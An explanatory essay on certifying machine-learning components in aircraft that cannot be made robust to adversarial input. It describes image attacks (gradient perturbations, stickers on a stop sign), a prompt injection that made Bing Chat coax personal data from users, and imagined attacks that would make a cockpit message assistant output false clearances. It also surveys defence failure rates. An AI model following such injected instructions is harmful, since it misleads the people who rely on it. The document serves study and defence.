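# Certifying AI components that cannot be made robust to adversarial input

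## What certification requires and why manipulable AI does not fit it

Certification is a public authority's formal finding that a design meets stated safety requirements. Civil aviation has one of the oldest and strictest certification systems, which developed around parts whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance and then check. Machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written instructions, fit this system badly. One reason is that they are vulnerable to adversarial input, which an attacker chooses to make the component produce a wrong or harmful output. For some functions, no known method removes this vulnerability. A manufacturer who wants to install such a component is asking the authority to approve an aircraft when both know that an outsider may be able to mislead part of it.

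Commercial aircraft carried no AI components in 2024, not even in their entertainment systems, according to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024). Researchers are developing many, though. Flight management and operation, which includes automatic landing and taxiing, made up 39% of the applications in the literature the paper reviewed.

### What the authority finds, and by what means

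*Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a part of the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, sets out the American procedure. The applicant, normally the manufacturer, must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how it showed this, and submit a statement certifying that it has complied. The FAA then examines the design and must itself find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors compensate for any provision it does not meet and give an equivalent level of safety. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Where the regulations lack adequate standards for a novel or unusual feature, the FAA writes special conditions for that product.

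So a design can be certified even if the law's drafters did not foresee it or it does not meet a particular provision, but not if the authority considers one of its features unsafe. Much therefore depends on whether a known weakness in one component counts as an unsafe feature of the aircraft.

Type certificates are issued for aircraft, engines and propellers. Smaller parts can receive their own approvals, but the FAA's general safety rule for airliner systems covers equipment as installed on the aeroplane. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that the proper word for a single piece of software is "qualification", not certification. Here, the *component* is the AI model with its immediate software, and the *system* is everything the authority approves together, including other equipment and crew procedures.

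Airworthiness requirements tend to be short and general. Under the central European ones, as Vidot and colleagues summarise them, avionics should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Such requirements do not specify what evidence to submit, so applicants use a *means of compliance*, which is a way of showing that a requirement holds, usually through a published standard. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's notice *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, the accepted means are not binding, but an applicant who follows them is presumed to comply, and the authorities must recognise that presumption. An applicant who chooses another route loses the presumption and must demonstrate compliance in full.

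For software, the usual means is a standard called DO-178C. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the primary document that the European, American and Canadian authorities use for software. According to *AC 20-115D*, the FAA circular that recognises it in the United States, the standard's guidance consists of objectives for each process in the software's life cycle, activities for meeting those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that the developer has met them.

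### Severity, probability and assurance level

The authority requires more evidence when a failure could have worse effects. The applicant works out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or worked incorrectly, and assigns the worst effect to a severity class. The FAA's guidance for airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ties each class to a tolerable probability. The letters in the last column below are development assurance levels, which specify how rigorously a manufacturer must develop software or complex hardware. They come from the FAA's guidance for smaller aeroplanes, *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), where they apply to the primary system in a commuter aircraft.

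| Severity | Typical worst effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, overloaded crew, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million or less | B |
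| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion or less | A |

Below these lies a class with no safety effect, for which the circulars set no probability target. Its software falls to level E.

The figure of one in a billion looks like a law of nature, but it comes from a simple division. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the usual derivation. Start from a goal of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each kill, and share the allowance out equally:

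10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA did the same calculation for light single-engine aeroplanes in 2011. Fatal accidents in poor visibility occurred about once in 10,000 hours, and systems caused about a tenth of them. Dividing that tenth among perhaps ten catastrophic conditions gives a target of one in a million hours for each, a thousand times looser than for an airliner, with level C instead of level A. The targets reflect past accident records and a judgement about what the public should expect from each kind of aircraft.

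For the catastrophic class, the 2024 guidance requires both a low enough probability of failure and a design in which no single failure can lead to a catastrophe. Under this guidance, the designer should assume that any single element may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. Failures that share a common cause count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

Assurance levels exist because probabilities suit some faults much better than others. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out, but software goes wrong because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code. The FAA classifies such mistakes as errors, which may cause failures but are not failures themselves. Exhaustive testing used to find these errors in simple equipment. In complex systems, it would either take far too long or be impossible because nobody can determine all the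 states the system may enter. The guidance therefore lets applicants rely on disciplined development, with more discipline required when the possible effect is worse, so in practice the assurance level substitutes for an error rate that nobody can measure.

The severity of a component's failure depends on how the component is used, so the same component can fall into very different severity classes. Luettig and colleagues built a prototype, a small neural network that identifies the kind of light plugged into an aircraft's electronics. If it fails to detect the cabin lights, there is no safety effect, because the emergency lighting still works. If it fails to detect all the emergency lights, the effect is hazardous. If it mistakes another device for a light and drives current through it, it may start a fire, which they class as catastrophic.

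### What counts as adversarial input

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took an image that a neural network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and changed every pixel by a tiny amount. They chose the direction of each change by computing which way would increase the network's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image, J is the network's error, ∇ₓJ is how much that error changes with each pixel, and ε is a step too small for a person to notice. The network labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

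That attack needs access to the digital image. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a physical marking can also cause a misclassification. Without tampering with the classifier's software or the camera, they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated one in 2023 against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Instructions hidden in the page made the assistant try to coax personal information out of the user. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text.

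Three other problems can look like adversarial input. An ordinary error is a wrong answer to a normal input that no attacker arranged, such as a runway missed in average weather. Unfamiliar input comes from conditions that the developers did not cover. A snow-covered runway, for example, may lie outside the component's *operational design domain*, the set of inputs for which engineers designed it. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), defines the term in roughly this way. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples from which the model learns, so the fault is already inside the finished component. An adversarial input can cause a failure even when the makers trained the component on clean data and installed it correctly, and even in perfect weather, well inside the operational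 design domain. More data, better detection of unfamiliar conditions and tighter control of the data supply are sensible measures, but they mostly address the other three problems.

The engineering literature uses "adversarial robustness" a little differently, which can mislead readers. Vidot and colleagues use it to mean that a model's output stays the same while its input varies within some region, whether the variation comes from noise, a faulty sensor or an attacker. They list physical attacks separately. A proof of robustness in this sense covers only the region the engineers picked, and a sticker can take the image far outside it.

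### Where software assurance breaks down

Conventional software assurance depends on tracing every requirement to lines of code and every line of code back to a requirement, so that a reviewer can spot code that serves no requirement. Vidot and colleagues use runway detection to explain why this does not work for a learned component. Nobody can write down all the ways a runway may look in every light, weather condition and camera, so developers collect millions of images and use training to derive what they cannot specify. The result is a very large formula full of learned numbers, none of which can be traced to a particular requirement. The usual activities can therefore no longer show that the component is free of unintended behaviour.

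Testing has to carry more of the weight, and statistical theory does offer some support. A typical guarantee, in the form that Vidot and colleagues give, reads

Pr( |r − r̂| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where r̂ is the error rate on a sample of data, r is the true error rate over all possible data, and ε is now the largest gap between the two that the guarantee allows. The gap stays within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The engineer picks δ in advance, and for a given model and a given δ, ε shrinks as the sample grows. This is useful against ordinary error. But r is an average, and it can be minute while damaging inputs still exist. A tester draws samples and hopes to come across those inputs. An attacker goes looking for them, often with a method like the one behind the gibbon, and needs only one that will work at the right moment.

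The legal requirement still applies. Vidot and colleagues expect the regulations to stay as they are, at least for models that stop learning before installation. They see the gap in the standards, which do not yet specify how an applicant can complete the demonstration. Authorities have since begun to draft guidance for AI. The NASA report lists the evidence that an applicant should gather, from the quality of the data to the behaviour of the model under disturbed and unexpected inputs. It deliberately leaves open how much of that evidence would be sufficient for a component of a given criticality, which is the hard question when the component has a well-known weakness that nobody can remove.

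### A landing aid and a message assistant

Two imagined components make the difficulty easier to handle. Both are frozen, meaning that they do not go on learning in service.

The *landing aid* is a neural network connected to a camera in the aircraft's nose. During the approach, it finds the runway in the image, calculates the aircraft's position relative to it, and sends the result to the autopilot and the pilots' displays. An attacker can manipulate the network's input by changing what the camera sees. Paint, a printed sheet on the grass or a projector near the threshold might be enough. The attacker needs no password or network connection, but would need to work out an effective pattern, perhaps by experimenting on a similar model. The worst output is a steady, plausible but wrong runway position in the last seconds before touchdown, which could lead the aircraft to hit the ground short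 of the runway. If the aircraft relied on the landing aid alone, that effect would be classed as catastrophic, which carries a target probability of one in a billion per flight hour and requires development at level A.

The *message assistant* is a language model that reads the air traffic control clearances, airline instructions, weather reports and airport notices sent to the cockpit as text. It summarises them, points out what has changed, and drafts replies and flight-plan entries for the pilots. Anyone who can send such a message can influence the model's input, and so can anyone whose words an honest sender might copy into one. An attacker could therefore be far from the aircraft and have no radio. The model's worst output is a false clearance that looks genuine, such as a descent to an altitude below the surrounding hills, or a summary that leaves out a real instruction to climb. If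 nothing else in the cockpit caught the mistake, the effect could be as catastrophic as a bad landing. A wrong gate number from the same model would only be an inconvenience.

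## When a weakness counts as irreducible

An *irreducible weakness* is a weakness to adversarial input that no known method removes at the scale and performance the function needs. An applicant who tells an authority that a component "cannot be made robust" may be making any of three claims. The first is that robustness has been proved impossible under certain assumptions. The second is that there is a long record of failed attempts but no proof of impossibility. The third is that engineers know how to make the component robust, but doing so would cause so many ordinary mistakes or refusals that it would no longer do its job. Each claim needs its own evidence. An applicant can easily confuse them, for example by citing a theorem about one class of models to excuse a weakness in a different class that researchers have so far failed to fix.

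### Impossibility proofs for image classifiers

By 2018 attackers had broken most published defences for image classifiers, often soon after publication, and several groups began to ask whether a defence was possible at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1. A classifier divides this space into regions, one per label. Geometry in thousands of dimensions defies intuition: if a region fills at least half of the space, nearly every point outside it is only a short step away from it. It follows that when a label's region fills no more than half of the space, a random image of that class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of an image that gets another label, with a probability of at least

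1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here ε is the straight-line distance between two images, and U is the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the whole space. If the class is evenly spread, U is 1, and the probability exceeds 99.9% at ε = 1. That distance is small, since two images with 3,072 pixel values each can be as far as 55 apart.

The theorem covers every classifier, including those not yet invented, but its guarantee weakens as U grows. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to match, so the images of a class occupy a tiny part of the space and U can be enormous. At ε = 1 the formula guarantees nothing once U passes about 3,400. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows the true distribution of real-world images. They called the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

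Nobody has proved that robustness is impossible for photographs. When later researchers measured how crowded real image data are, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that this geometric effect could not be the only cause of the weakness. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) studied CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It found that even if an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the geometry allows a classifier that is robust on more than 93.7% of images. This does not show that anybody could train such a classifier. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) pointed out that the calculation ignores the images' labels, so the true ceiling may be lower. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that robust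 classifiers exist for strongly concentrated data, but gave no general method for building one.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) proves that in some problems, a classifier with very high accuracy on clean examples must have low accuracy under attack. It constructs a two-class problem with one strong clue, which is right with probability p, and many faint clues, which are almost perfectly reliable together but which an attacker can reverse with tiny changes. Any classifier with an error rate of at most δ on clean examples is right under attack at most p/(1 − p) · δ of the time. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean examples is right on at most 19% of attacked ones, whereas a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right on 95% of both. The problem was designed to have this structure, so only measurement can show whether a runway camera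 faces a similar trade-off.

### Impossibility proofs for language models

The theorems about language models are newer and come closer to a real impossibility, though each has an exit. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the step that turns each word fragment, or *token*, into a list of numbers. The same token becomes the same numbers whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. A test that tries to work out from these representations which of the two wrote the text, when both are equally likely, has an error rate of at least

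½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are and reaches 1 only if they do not overlap at all. Some error therefore remains wherever they overlap. Training cannot close the gap with certainty either, because it covers a finite number of phrasings and an attacker can express the same content in practically unlimited ways. The authors conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that irrelevant changes of wording never alter a decision such as whether to use a tool.

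The argument shows that a model is not guaranteed to behave correctly, which is a weaker claim than that it will certainly fail. A model might behave correctly on phrasings that nobody has checked, and in the paper's small test two models refused all five injected requests. The overlap in the network's deeper layers is an assumption, supported by measurements on one model. The theorem does not apply to designs that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by construction, or that have a separate program authorise actions.

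A second proof concerns *wrappers*, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a wrapper cannot make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. On a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the wrapper leaves every safe prompt before the boundary unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave the prompt on the boundary unchanged, and that prompt's output is not strictly safe. The proof checker Lean has verified the theory.

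How much this matters in practice depends on what lies near the boundary. The basic theorem establishes only that some prompt lies exactly at the threshold, and that prompt may be harmless enough. To prove that there is a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that risk rises steeply there. Their result does not rule out defences such as better training, changes to the model, hard blocklists, output checks and human review. A wrapper that replaced every prompt with the same harmless one would also be perfectly safe, but only by giving up all usefulness.

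*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that reject prompts instead of rewriting them. The proof assumes the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which anyone can set quickly but which take a fixed amount of computing to solve. Under that assumption, there are language models that cannot be protected by any filter much faster than the model, because an attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The authors concede that the model in their proof may be contrived, so an authority could not infer from it that a particular message assistant has this flaw. The authority could still reject a general claim that a filter much faster than the model will protect any model.

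### How robust image networks are today

For images, the case that the weakness is irreducible rests mainly on the track record of defenses and on their drawbacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks trained on adversarial examples to resist them with ordinary networks for the same task. The measured rows below come from that benchmark. The guaranteed row comes from *LipNeXt* (2026), which compares networks with built-in mathematical limits on their sensitivity to input changes.

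| Images | Largest change allowed | Networks | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in each pixel value | Most robust of 98 | 93.6% | 75.28%, measured |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in each pixel value | Average of 38 | 66.61% | 32.12%, measured |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in each pixel value | Average of 30 | 73.12% | 46.69%, measured |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 in straight-line distance | AOL, a 2022 network | 71.6% | 49.0%, guaranteed |

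CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones. The measured figures are the share of images classified correctly under a standard set of attacks, and a better attack could lower them. The best robust network for CIFAR-10 still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack. Without an attack, it misclassifies 6.4%, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. Part of that difference comes from the ordinary network's better design. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were still less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the component is used for. A landing aid that misreads more runways in ordinary weather could easily cause more deaths than it prevents by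 resisting attacks.

The guaranteed figures work differently. Suppose that a change of size d in the image can change any of the network's output scores by at most L · d, and that the winning score leads the next one by m. No change smaller than

m / (2L)

can then alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Networks with such a limit provide the certificate in the course of a single ordinary calculation, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain in their review of ten years of this work. They report that the gap between measured and guaranteed robustness has narrowed. It remains wide. A straight-line distance of 108/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only about 2 steps, where the measured test allowed 8. The *LipNeXt* networks beat earlier ones on every other measure in the paper's main comparison, but the bar was low on harder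 data: on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the earlier network BRONet had guaranteed answers for 12.1% of images at the same distance.

Some researchers have settled for less than a worst-case guarantee. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a doctoral thesis written partly at Airbus, bounds the average risk over many possible disturbances. Because it covers only the average, this bound helps against noise but not against an attacker.

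None of these figures covers a printed sheet beside a runway, which changes the image far more than the benchmarks allow. A network could therefore score well on all four rows and still fail during a landing approach.

### How language-model defences have held up

Defences against prompt injection have a worse record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against either prompt injection or *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, and from as little as 1% to above 95% against two defences that mark or repeat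 the trusted text. The most resistant of four detection programs let through 71% of attacks. More than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in every scenario that the researchers compared, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

The tests differed from defence to defence, so the percentages do not rank them. They do show that a low score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. The paper also points out that testing can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust.

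Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed the pattern, though attack success rates were lower in some settings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an attacker can try more than once. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually cannot, but they had only one turn and had to hide the attack from the user.

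*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small open model and found that the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The comparison is slightly biased against the defences, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered only 40 that the researchers had chosen for being vulnerable.

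*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine ways to protect secrets in a model's instructions. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging, but it does not carry over directly to the message assistant, because a false clearance may look exactly like a real one, whereas a program can search an answer for a secret it has on file.

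### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a reason to expect this record to continue. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, begins with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. This works because a database treats instructions and data differently.

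A language model has no such boundary for a programmer to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from a single stream of text. Developers can train the model to prioritize the real instructions, and they can mark outside material as data or scan it for suspicious phrases. In David C's view, these measures all try to add a distinction that the technology itself does not have, so they make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. Lists of forbidden phrases are particularly weak, since an attacker can always find another wording.

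Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when an outsider tricks it into misusing its special privileges. Most confused deputies can be repaired, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore limit the likelihood and damage of an attack, and a language model may not belong in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The missing boundary and the record of broken defences together make a persuasive case that attacks will always work. The missing boundary alone does not prove this, because a model could in principle learn to behave as though it had one. David C is also cautious, writing that prompt injection "may never" have a complete cure of the kind that SQL injection has. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that, in present practice, separators and role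 labels are useful but do not form a hard security boundary.

### A network whose errors fit in a table

Not every neural network has an irreducible weakness. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., German Aerospace Center [DLR], August 2026) gives a counterexample from aviation. It concerns collision avoidance equipment, which warns pilots about a nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid it. The next generation of this equipment, ACAS X, gets its advice from a table calculated in advance. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer has about 512 MB.

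A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong. The DLR team trained networks on the whole table, then ran them on every point of the input grid and stored the correct advice for each point where a network had erred. In operation, a checking program uses the stored advice if the current situation is on this list and the network's advice otherwise, so a less accurate network only makes the list longer.

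The team built two such *safety nets* for simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal one uses 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, about 2.2 million in total. The networks alone match the table's advice at 99.65% of these points, and the whole system takes up 4.76 MiB. The vertical one uses nine networks with 4,053,465 points each, about 36 million in total. Its networks match the table at 97.77% of the points, and the system takes up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the list of errors. With the error lists included, both systems give the table's advice at every grid point.

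Real aircraft fly between grid points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest point and gives the advice for that point. The guarantee does not establish that this is the best advice for the actual situation, and the original table-based designs interpolate between points instead. But rounding helps security because the networks never receive an input that the engineers have not checked. An attacker who searches for a strange combination of speeds and angles gets the correct answer for the nearest grid point. Someone who falsified the other aircraft's position could still make the system give advice that is correct for a situation that does not exist, but a conventional table would have the same problem.

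Scaling up will take work. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft fly at one fixed speed, and one of its networks now has 53,792 points. The full specification would need about 1.2 billion, which a computer can still work through.

Camera images and text messages have too many possible forms to check each one. Even a CIFAR-10 picture, 32 pixels square, has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, or roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible forms. The DLR team also had the right answer for every point before it trained anything, but nobody has the right answer for every possible runway image. Rounding would not help either, because it relies on similar inputs needing similar answers. That is usually true of altitudes and speeds, but a small difference in pixels can hide an obstacle, and the word "not" can reverse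 a clearance.

An applicant could make the message assistant's input countable by accepting only a fixed list of standard messages. A conventional program could then do most of the assistant's job, but the assistant could no longer read free text, which it was installed to do. Whether a weakness is irreducible therefore depends on the function and the inputs it has to accept, so an authority should ask early whether a narrower function would be enough.

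### A claim that may expire

All of this reflects what engineers know in 2026, so one could object that "irreducible" just means "unsolved so far". History offers some support for this. SQL injection was once common on websites and is now rare. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overwrites a program's memory and runs as code. The industry took about three decades to contain those, using many partial measures. Human pilots also recognise runways without being fooled by faint pixel patterns, so a robust recogniser seems physically possible.

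One candidate fix for language models, ASIDE, gives instructions and data different internal representations from the first layer on, so the impossibility theorem of Pant and colleagues does not apply to a model that uses it. This does not by itself make the model secure, because it must still learn to treat the two differently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, with the qualifier "if attainable".

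The three claims would stop applying in different ways. A correct theorem stays true, but it stops being relevant once a developer builds a model that doesn't meet its assumptions. One success could end a record of failure, though the 12 defences show how often an apparent success fails once somebody attacks it seriously. The accuracy lost by making a component robust tends to shrink gradually, so a robust landing aid that is too inaccurate today may be good enough after a few more years of research.

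A certifier can treat irreducibility as a dated finding about a particular function and kind of attack, without predicting whether a cure will arrive. It can have the applicant list the methods it tried, what each achieved and which of the three claims it is making. The finding should never excuse the applicant from using measures that reduce the weakness. The certifier should base approval on the assumption that an attack on the component can succeed. If a cure arrives later, that assumption will have been too cautious, but the aircraft will be no less safe. Relying on a promising cure could leave the aircraft unsafe if the cure fails.

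The finding also needs a review date and a description of the evidence that would overturn it. For the landing aid, that evidence could be a guarantee that covers physical markings at the accuracy the landing requires. For the message assistant, it could be an enforced separation of instructions from data that independent, adaptive attackers have tried hard to break and failed. Until an applicant produces such evidence, the protections around the component should stay in place.

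## Why an attacker cannot be treated as a random failure

Nobody can derive a rate of successful attacks on an AI component the way engineers derive a failure rate for a pump. An applicant will still ask for such a rate if approval has to assume that an attack can succeed, because authorities accept small probabilities for most other hazards on an aircraft. One successful attack in a billion flight hours would meet even the strictest target.

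### How failure rates combine

Engineers usually do the calculation with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down to the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of two failures if the event needs both, and add them if either one is enough, which is a good approximation when both probabilities are small. If each of two displays fails on one flight in 10,000, both fail on the same flight with a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, and at least one fails with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

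This works only if each part has a stable failure rate that can be estimated from tests or service records, if conditions in service resemble those under which the data was collected, and if failures are independent. Safety assessments do not assign such a rate to conventional software. However, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning lets an applicant estimate a learned model's probability of failure from its error rate, although it concedes in a footnote that relating the two is challenging.

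Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows what such an estimate looks like. A camera on a taxiing aircraft feeds a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of 12 successive images. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, independently of the other images, the system fails when there are 7 or more misses:

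Pr(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. At p = 0.1 the result is about 5 in 100,000, well within the target. So a network that is wrong on one image in ten can be part of a system that almost never fails, provided its errors on different images are independent.

The network's misses may not be independent. Pai concedes that successive images of the same sign are not, and that a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image. He defends the formula as a way to set requirements, and says that engineers must then verify the system on real image sequences. If the misses bunched together completely, so that the network missed one sign in ten in all 12 images, the system would fail 10% of the time even without an attacker, or 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts.

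### Chosen inputs

Pai's definition of a model's failure probability makes it easy to see what an attacker changes:

Pr(failure) = Σ w(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. The term w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs. Training and testing fix w, but Pr(x) depends on the conditions in which the model is used. Suppose a landing aid is wrong on one in 10,000 randomly chosen approach images. An attacker who finds one of those images, or makes a new one by laying a printed sheet on the grass, can raise Pr(x) to 1 for that image. The sum is then 1, even though the component has not changed and the measured error rate was correct.

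A component's failure rate therefore depends on the source of its inputs. Rain and dust reach a sensor whether or not they make it fail, so last year's records are a fair guide to next year. An attacker picks inputs because they cause failure. In Pai's example, a sticker on the sign would appear in all 12 images and could cause a miss in each, so the rule that tolerates six misses would give little protection.

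Pai's calculation assumes that nothing introduces adversarial changes into the images, and it leaves robustness to later work. Pai suggests that this work could reserve part of the permitted error for failures of robustness, perhaps measured by how often abnormal inputs cause them. This could work for fog or a dirty lens, but it is hard to see how it could work for an attacker, who decides how often the abnormal input appears.

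### Averages and worst cases

EASA's concept paper asks applicants for *generalisation bounds*, which limit how far a model's error in operation can exceed its error during development. One that it cites, from statistical learning theory, limits the gap to

√( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the family could label in every possible way. With d at one million and ten million training images, the formula allows a gap of about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Getting the gap down to one point would take about 120 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests bounds from a separate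 test set in the meantime. Those are more practical. Pai needs 26,393 independent test images to estimate the sign detector's error to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of being further off.

Sharper bounds would help with ordinary errors but not against an attacker, because even with a gap of zero, the engineers would know only the exact average error. A worst-case bound has to hold for every input in some region, as the guarantees for networks with limited sensitivity do.

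The concept paper covers part of this. It warns that the errors in question are averages, and it calls for separate tests with adversarial cases. It says that formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, will hopefully help to find such cases, but that they currently seem limited to local evaluations, which cover only the neighbourhood of particular inputs.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

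1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attacks is therefore more likely than not to fail against someone who spends an afternoon making 100 attempts.

AI developers have begun to publish prompt injection results by number of attempts, so one can compare the formula with measurements. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures, from late 2025, come from the security firm Gray Swan and appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Claude Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

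| Model and setting | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |

Repetition helped the attackers a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. This is probably because some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an attack that has failed once is less likely than average to succeed on the next attempt. When the chances differ between scenarios, the formula gives an upper limit on the attackers' success rate. Attackers can exceed that limit if they learn from their failures, which the formula assumes they do not. The setting also matters. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6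 failed.

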